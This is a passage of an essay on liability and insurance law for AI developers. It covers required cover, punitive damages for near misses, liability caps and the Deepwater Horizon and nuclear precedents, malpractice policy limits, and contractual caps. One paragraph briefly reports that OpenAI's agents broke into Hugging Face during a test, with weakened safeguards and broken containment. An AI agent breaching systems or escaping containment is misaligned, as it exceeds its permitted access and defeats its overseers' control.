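Requiring more cover might not make a developer more careful. Suppose that a month of extra testing would halve a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion accident, but the delay would cost the developer $1 billion in profit. Even if the developer had to pay for the whole accident, testing would save it only $50 million on average, so it would skip the testing even if it had more assets or a larger insurance policy. Yet the delay might cost society very little, because most of the lost profit would go to a competitor.

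A rule that applied to every developer could make companies more careful. Trout argues that insurers could set minimum safety conditions for catastrophic risks, which would raise standards across the industry. If every developer had to spend a month running the same tests, none would fall behind the others by doing so. Trout favours a single mutual insurer, which would have no competitor to draw away its customers by asking fewer questions. It could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because its rivals would benefit too.

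The amount of required cover can matter even for a rich company if the company is overconfident. Imagine a developer that could easily pay for a $10 billion accident but believes the yearly chance of one is 0.1 percent, when it is really 1 percent. A precaution that costs $20 million a year would halve the chance, but the developer thinks this would save it only $5 million a year, so it declines. Now suppose it has to buy $4 billion of cover from an insurer that knows the true chance. The precaution would lower its yearly premium by $20 million, and the developer believes it would also save $3 million a year on the $6 billion it would still have to pay itself. The total saving of $23 million is more than the precaution costs, so the developer now takes it.

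This only works if the insurer judges the danger better than the developer does. An insurer that overestimates the risk would push the developer into precautions that aren't worth their cost. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, which would probably underestimate the risk, as its owner does. But if an outside insurer can't judge how careful a developer is either, the ban would recreate the problem of the $12 billion company, which became less careful because the law made it buy insurance.

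If Trout is right, legislators should judge a minimum partly by how it affects the insurer's behavior. An insurer that can lose $50 million on a developer may do little more than send a questionnaire, but one that can lose $2 billion has good reason to hire experts and refuse cover until the developer fixes the problems they find.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Insurers' losses are also limited. An insurer that sells a $4 billion policy pays $4 billion whether the harm is $10 billion or $1 trillion. If a developer has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 million a year, but the risk adds only $40,000 to the premium. Weil accepts that premiums will hardly reflect such risks.

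Weil's first answer is that many precautions, such as better protection against model theft and closer monitoring of AI agents, guard against both ordinary and extreme harms. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Weil notes that the failures involved, weakened safeguards and broken containment, could also lead to a much worse disaster. The argument is persuasive for general security, but less so for a precaution such as removing a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, which may prevent few of the claims an insurer expects to pay.

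Weil's other answer, which doesn't require a higher minimum, is for courts to award punitive damages, beyond compensation, when a company causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. Courts would set the amount so that the company pays for the risk it took. It would pay while still solvent, rather than after a disaster that no one could pay for.

Suppose the company with $1 billion in assets can expect 20 near misses for every $10 billion accident with the same cause, so without the precaution it has a 20 percent chance of a near miss each year. A real accident would leave $9 billion of the harm unpaid, and dividing that by 20 gives punitive damages of $450 million per near miss. The precaution cuts the chance of a near miss to 10 percent, which saves the company an average of $45 million a year in punitive damages. With the $5 million it already saved on its own assets,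 its gain is $50 million a year, the same as society's, so it takes the precaution without any insurance.

A court would have little evidence for deciding whether the true figure is 20, which makes the damages $450 million, or 200, which makes them $45 million. Some disasters may also come without a near miss, or after one that harms nobody and so gives nobody a reason to sue. A company that faces a $450 million penalty has a strong incentive to hide its near misses, the events engineers most need to learn from.

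US law would have to change as well. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were ten or more times the compensation. A near miss that did $1 million of damage would therefore rarely lead to more than about $9 million in punitive damages, a fiftieth of the amount in the example. Fines set by statute might avoid that limit, but current ones are small. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million.

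A company would also have to be able to pay the punitive damages. Several states don't allow insurance for them, so the law might have to require the company to hold $450 million in assets instead of cover. That would exclude many start-ups, but it is far less than the $3 billion of insurance otherwise needed to make the company take the same precaution.

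## What a liability cap does to victims and to care

A law that requires cover must also settle what happens to losses above it. US law leaves trucking companies liable for the rest without limit. The European Parliament's draft capped liability at the insured amount. US nuclear law requires $500 million of insurance for each site but caps the industry's liability for an accident at about $16 billion.

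### One loss under three laws

Suppose an AI system does $8 billion of harm and the law requires its developer to carry $500 million of cover. The table shows who would pay if the developer had $1 billion of its own, and if it had $100 billion.

| Developer's assets | Liability cap | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | none | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
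| $1 billion | $500 million | $0.5 billion | nothing | $7.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| $100 billion | none | $0.5 billion | $7.5 billion | nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $0.5 billion | nothing | $7.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $3 billion |

The $5 billion cap makes no difference to the smaller developer, which runs out of money long before paying that much. The $500 million cap keeps that developer out of bankruptcy but costs its victims $1 billion. The same cap costs the richer developer's victims $7.5 billion, all of which the company could have paid, so a cap equal to the required cover saves the most money for companies that could pay without it.

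### The argument for a high cap

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes capping developers' liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a fixed sum, and nobody else would be liable.

Trout answers the objection that a liability cap makes companies less careful by arguing that a company's liability is already limited by how much money it has. A cap well above that amount doesn't reduce what victims can collect, and mandatory insurance increases it. If the law in the example kept the $5 billion cap but raised the required cover to $4 billion, victims of the smaller developer would recover $5 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

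All of that improvement comes from the insurance. Trout argues that the cap makes the insurance affordable, because premiums for such large and uncertain risks would otherwise be too high. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest, because the insurer on a $4 billion policy pays at most $4 billion in claims, whether or not the developer owes more. Making the developer alone liable probably helps insurers more, and a law could do that without a cap.

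Trout also doubts that very high liability buys much extra safety, because a developer that already stands to lose a huge sum will have taken most of the available precautions against a rare disaster. Trout expects that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would lead developers to cut back their activity rather than take more care. The $200 billion figure is an illustration with no calculation behind it, and it is already outdated, at about a ninth of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. Market value is not cash, but a company that size might well be able to pay more than $200 billion, in which case the solvency argument no longer holds for it. To stay "well above" what developers can pay, the cap would have to rise as they grow.

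Society should also sometimes want less activity. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for an expected harm of $100 million a year. Under a $200 billion cap, the developer expects to pay only $20 million a year. If the system earns $60 million a year, the developer keeps running it, but would shut it down if it were liable for the whole disaster and able to pay. Shutting it down is right if the system is worth only the $60 million it earns, but wrong if it also brings the public $100 million a year in benefits that the developer can't charge for.

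Trout thinks frontier AI may well have such benefits and counts them as a reason to keep premiums affordable. AI as a whole may have them, but a cap helps a system that writes spam as much as one that speeds up drug research.

### The argument against

Victims bear whatever harm exceeds the cap, and the company gains nothing by preventing that part. In the earlier example, a company with $12 billion of assets would spend $20 million a year to halve the 1 percent chance of a $10 billion accident, because that saves it $50 million a year on average. With its liability capped at $2 billion, the saving falls to $10 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company skips it. An emergency shutdown that kept the harm to $3 billion would save the company nothing, since it would owe $2 billion either way.

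### Why BP paid more than $75 million

When BP's Macondo well blew out in April 2010 and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, the Oil Pollution Act set a $75 million cap on liability for damages from a spill at an offshore facility. These damages include the losses of fishermen, hotels and property owners. BP also had to pay for the clean-up, without limit.

BP later put its total cost at about $65 billion. That includes clean-up and penalties, which the cap never covered, but the damages alone were many times the $75 million cap. In an October 2010 filing, BP (2010) told the federal court in Louisiana that it had chosen to waive the cap and had already paid claims many times larger. It had also set up a $20 billion compensation fund, more than 260 times the cap, under pressure from the Obama administration (Claims Journal, 2010).

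BP had promised in public to pay all legitimate claims, and it had a large American business to protect. It might also have lost the cap in court, because the Act lifts the limit if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety regulation caused the spill. BP denied gross negligence in the same filing, but relying on the cap would have meant fighting over that point with every claimant. In September 2014 the court did find BP grossly negligent, though under a different statute. *Gross Negligence under the US Clean Water Act and General Maritime Law* (Van Hende and Wawryk, 2014) discusses that ruling.

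Low caps can do harm even though some companies waive them. Claimants got more than the cap because BP was rich and under national scrutiny. BP's filing named three other companies responsible under the Act, Transocean, Anadarko and MOEX, none of which had expressly waived the cap. A small operator with few other American interests would have had good reason to rely on it.

The cap did little for BP either. If BP expected the cap to hold, it had too little reason to be careful, and if it expected to pay more anyway, the cap didn't give it the certainty that is supposed to justify having one. A leading AI developer whose model shut down thousands of hospitals would probably face the same pressure to pay more than a statutory cap required.

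### Is the nuclear cap a subsidy?

A company with capped liability avoids a cost, which economists have tried to estimate for US nuclear plants. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the nuclear regulator's estimate of how likely the worst accident was. They fitted a curve to these two points that gave a probability for losses of every size, then used it to calculate how much harm above the cap a reactor could be expected to cause in an average year.

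The liability cap gave each nuclear reactor an estimated subsidy of $60 million a year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million. The estimated subsidy fell to $22 million a year after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

In a comment with the same title, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that the earlier study had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the $22 million to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million. A decade later, in *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, the Congressional Budget Office used engineering studies of accidents instead of premiums and estimated the subsidy at only about $600,000. It added that even a subsidy ten times as large would be worth only about 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. The office's arithmetic is hard to follow, because it describes a $500 billion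 accident three times in 100 million years, which works out at $15,000 a year.

Some defenders of the cap denied that it subsidized the industry. Benjamin Zycher argued in 1992 that no accident had ever cost more than the limit, so the government had given the industry nothing. An industry representative told the Senate that plants pay for their required cover and include the cost in the price of electricity. Anthony Heyes answered both in the magazine Regulation (2002). He wrote that if the government paid his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. He added that the price of electricity includes the cost of the required cover, but not the cost of the risk above the cap.

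Heyes is right that a cap that might one day apply is worth something to the company it protects. But he called both academic estimates of that value, including his own, "at best, unreliable". They assume that someone at an insurance company knows the true odds of a disaster and has set the premium accordingly, and Heyes thought no such person existed.

The same difficulty would arise with AI. In the earlier formula for AI losses, the number a measures how quickly large losses become rare. If any loss above $10 trillion is counted as $10 trillion, a $200 billion cap would save developers an average of about $4 million per serious incident if a is 1.5, and about $390 million if a is 1. Nobody has the data to say which value is closer, so a legislature that adopts the cap can't know whether it is saving developers the smaller amount or about a hundred times more.

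There is even less evidence on how a cap affects care. Heyes had little doubt that an operator with more to lose will work harder to prevent an accident. But a nuclear operator also stands to lose its plant and its reputation, and federal inspectors limit how far it can neglect safety. When the City of Toronto and others challenged Canada's nuclear cap in court in the 1990s, the economist Ralph Winter testified that accidents are more likely when operators are liable for only a few cents of each dollar of harm. He said he could not tell, however, whether the risk was 13 percent or 35 percent higher.

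An AI developer has fewer of these other reasons to be careful. A faulty model can do enormous damage without harming the developer's own buildings or computers, and no American agency inspects AI laboratories as closely as the nuclear regulator inspects reactors. A cap would therefore probably reduce care more in AI than it has in nuclear power, though this is a judgment.

Heyes accepted that a cap can be justified if it makes up for another market failure. Nuclear power was once a new industry that needed help to get started. Congress meant its cap to last ten years, but it was still in force 45 years later. Trout's point about AI's public benefits is the same kind of argument, and it raises the same question of why the help should take the form of a cap. Heyes suggested that a government that wants to favour an industry should simply give it money. Unlike a grant, a cap removes some of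 a company's reasons to prevent accidents.

### When a policy limit works as a cap

Even where the law doesn't cap liability, a defendant's insurance limit can cap what victims receive. Zeiler, Silver and colleagues (2007), in *Physicians' Insurance Limits and Malpractice Payments*, studied 9,525 payments that settled malpractice claims against Texas doctors between 1990 and 2003. In 98.5 percent of the cases they could compare, the patient received no more than the doctor's policy limit. About 16 percent of the payments were between 95 and 100 percent of the limit, and most of those matched it exactly.

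The 98.5 percent is weak evidence by itself, because many patients may have lost less than the limit. The cluster of payments at the limit is stronger evidence, especially because it shrinks as policies get larger, from 35 percent of payments under policies of up to $250,000 to 3.5 percent under policies of more than $1 million.

Jury verdicts give the clearest evidence because they show what the patient was owed. Silver, Hyman and colleagues (2015) report in *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money* that winning patients collected 87 percent of verdicts below the policy limit, but only 15 percent of the amounts above it. Over 18 years, doctors paid their own money above the limit in only 77 of 12,383 claims.

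Silver and colleagues explain this with the choice that a patient's lawyer faces. Suppose a doctor has a $500,000 policy and another $250,000 that a court could take. The insurer offers the full $500,000 if the patient releases the doctor. A patient who refuses gives up a certain $500,000 for a chance at $750,000, and comes out ahead on average only if the chance of winning is above 67 percent. Years of delay and the cost of a trial push the required odds higher. The lawyer pays for the trial and receives only a share of any extra money.

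Baker, Helland and Klick (2015), in *Everything’s Bigger in Texas*, point to a custom instead. Research suggests that plaintiffs leave a doctor's personal assets alone unless the doctor is grossly underinsured. Silver and colleagues doubt that the custom has much effect, since the costs alone would lead plaintiffs to do the same.

The disagreement matters for anyone who sets a minimum. If lawyers follow a custom, they may treat a company that carries the legal minimum as properly insured, and the minimum would then act as a cap that no legislature enacted. If they are weighing costs, the result depends on how much they could collect beyond the insurance. Texas did not require doctors to carry any minimum, so its data can't settle which explanation is right. The state also protects debtors generously, for example by shielding a family home of any value from creditors.

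The arithmetic suggests that AI start-ups would benefit from such an informal cap and the largest developers would not. If a start-up has $10 million of insurance and $5 million of its own, its victims face the same choice as in the doctor's case, and should refuse the insurance money only if they have more than a 67 percent chance of winning everything. Victims of the developer with $100 billion in the earlier table who lost $8 billion should refuse a $500 million offer if that chance is more than about 6 percent. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which it agreed to pay from its own funds, fits this pattern. But hospitals and nursing homes in Texas don't fit it, since they paid about as small a share of large verdicts as doctors did, although they are richer and have less protection from creditors.

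A low policy limit can also keep a victim from filing a claim. Lawyers told Silver and colleagues that they routinely turn down patients whose doctors carry too little insurance. The average limit in the Texas data fell from $974,000 in 1986 to $619,000 in 2003, even before adjusting for inflation. The researchers want states to require doctors to carry a minimum amount of cover and to index that minimum.

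From 1976 to 1985, a large New York malpractice insurer resisted selling policies above $1 million because it believed that higher limits would only lead to higher awards. Truckers make the same argument today against a higher insurance minimum. The Texas figures suggest that higher limits do increase what claimants receive, but where a verdict has already established the loss, the extra money is compensation the victim was owed.

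### Caps in AI companies' contracts

AI companies also limit their liability by contract. With some exceptions, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its agreement with business customers, limit what either side can owe the other to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and lost data. This is according to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes the same 12-month limit in OpenAI's agreement with its business customers.

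A clause like this binds the customer who accepted it but not third parties. Suppose a hospital pays a developer $200,000 a year for a diagnostic model. A fault in the model injures a patient, who loses $3 million, and the hospital loses another $1 million from cancelled operations. Under the clause, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The patient never agreed to the clause, so it does not reduce any claim they have against the developer.

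The contract can still affect who pays in the end. If the patient sues the hospital instead and wins $3 million, the clause may also limit how much of that the hospital can recover from the developer. Developers can therefore shift much of the cost of their mistakes to their customers, even though the injured person is owed just as much.

A contractual cap is less troubling than a statutory one, because a customer can refuse the terms, ask for a lower price or buy its own insurance. Shavell's point about well-informed buyers applies to these contracts. But a small clinic has little chance of renegotiating the standard terms of a company worth over a trillion dollars, and it may not be able to judge how often the model fails.

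The European Parliament's draft regulation would have gone further than most contract law. Article 2 voids any agreement between an operator and a victim that limits the victim's rights under the regulation, including one made after the accident. A waiver of those rights signed by the hospital's patients would have had no effect. The article would probably not have helped the hospital against the developer, because a hospital that runs a diagnostic model would itself be an operator, and the draft doesn't count a system's operator among its victims. The resolution also asks the Commission to consider whether the EU needs rules against such clauses in business contracts generally.

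### Ways to soften a cap

Legislators can limit the damage a cap does by lifting it for gross negligence, as the Oil Pollution Act does. This gives companies a reason to avoid the worst carelessness, but ordinary carelessness stays under the cap, and victims may wait a long time to learn whether the cap applies. In the Deepwater Horizon case, that ruling came more than four years after the blowout. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supports, is an extreme version of the same idea. It would set a cap of zero on the largest harms for developers that published safety reports and were not reckless.

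Gross negligence would be hard to prove in AI because experts have not agreed on what ordinary care requires. The Act's other exception, for breaking a federal safety regulation, is easier to apply where detailed rules exist. An AI law could instead lift the cap when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. Courts could check that fairly easily, but developers would have a reason to promise as little as possible. A list of required tests written by a regulator would avoid this problem.

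A cap can also treat injured people better than owners of damaged property. Suppose an accident causes €2.8 million of injuries and €9.2 million of property damage, and the operator owes at most €3 million in total. The table compares three ways of dividing the money.

| Rule | Injured people receive | Property owners receive |
|---|---|---|
| everyone shares €3 million in proportion | €0.7 million | €2.3 million |
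| €2 million for injuries and €1 million for property | €2 million | €1 million |
| injured people first, property owners from what is left | €2.8 million | €0.2 million |

The Parliament's draft sets separate sums for injury and property damage and applies its pro-rata rule within each, so claims for a burnt-out warehouse can't use up the money for people in hospital. Paying injured people first protects them even better, and there is a good case for it because businesses usually insure their buildings already. Without such a rule, the warehouse's insurer could claim back what it paid and compete with the injured for the same €3 million.

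Any rule for sharing a fixed sum is hard to apply when claims arrive late. The Parliament's draft gives injured people 30 years to claim, and nobody can work out each victim's share until the total claimed is known. The operator would have to hold money back for decades or pay early claimants in full and leave too little for someone who falls ill in year 20. A law could reserve part of the sum for late claims, but the size of the reserve would be a guess.

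Public money above the cap can fully compensate victims whichever rule applies. Trout envisages government reinsurance or indemnities for risks too large for private insurers. The Parliament rejected an EU fund paid for with public money but encouraged temporary national ones. Victims are far better off with a firm promise of payment than with a chance that politicians will be generous after a disaster. But the promise gives the company no more reason to take care, since it still pays only up to the cap.

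The government could restore the company's incentive to take care by charging it for the promise to cover damage above the cap. In the $10 billion example with a $2 billion cap, the public would pay the other $8 billion. A fair yearly fee would be $80 million without the precaution and $40 million with it. The precaution would save the company $40 million in fees and $10 million on its own liability, the same $50 million a year it would save without a cap. But to set the fee, the government would have to see how careful the company was and know the odds of a disaster. Estimates of such a fee can differ widely, as the dispute over the nuclear subsidy shows.
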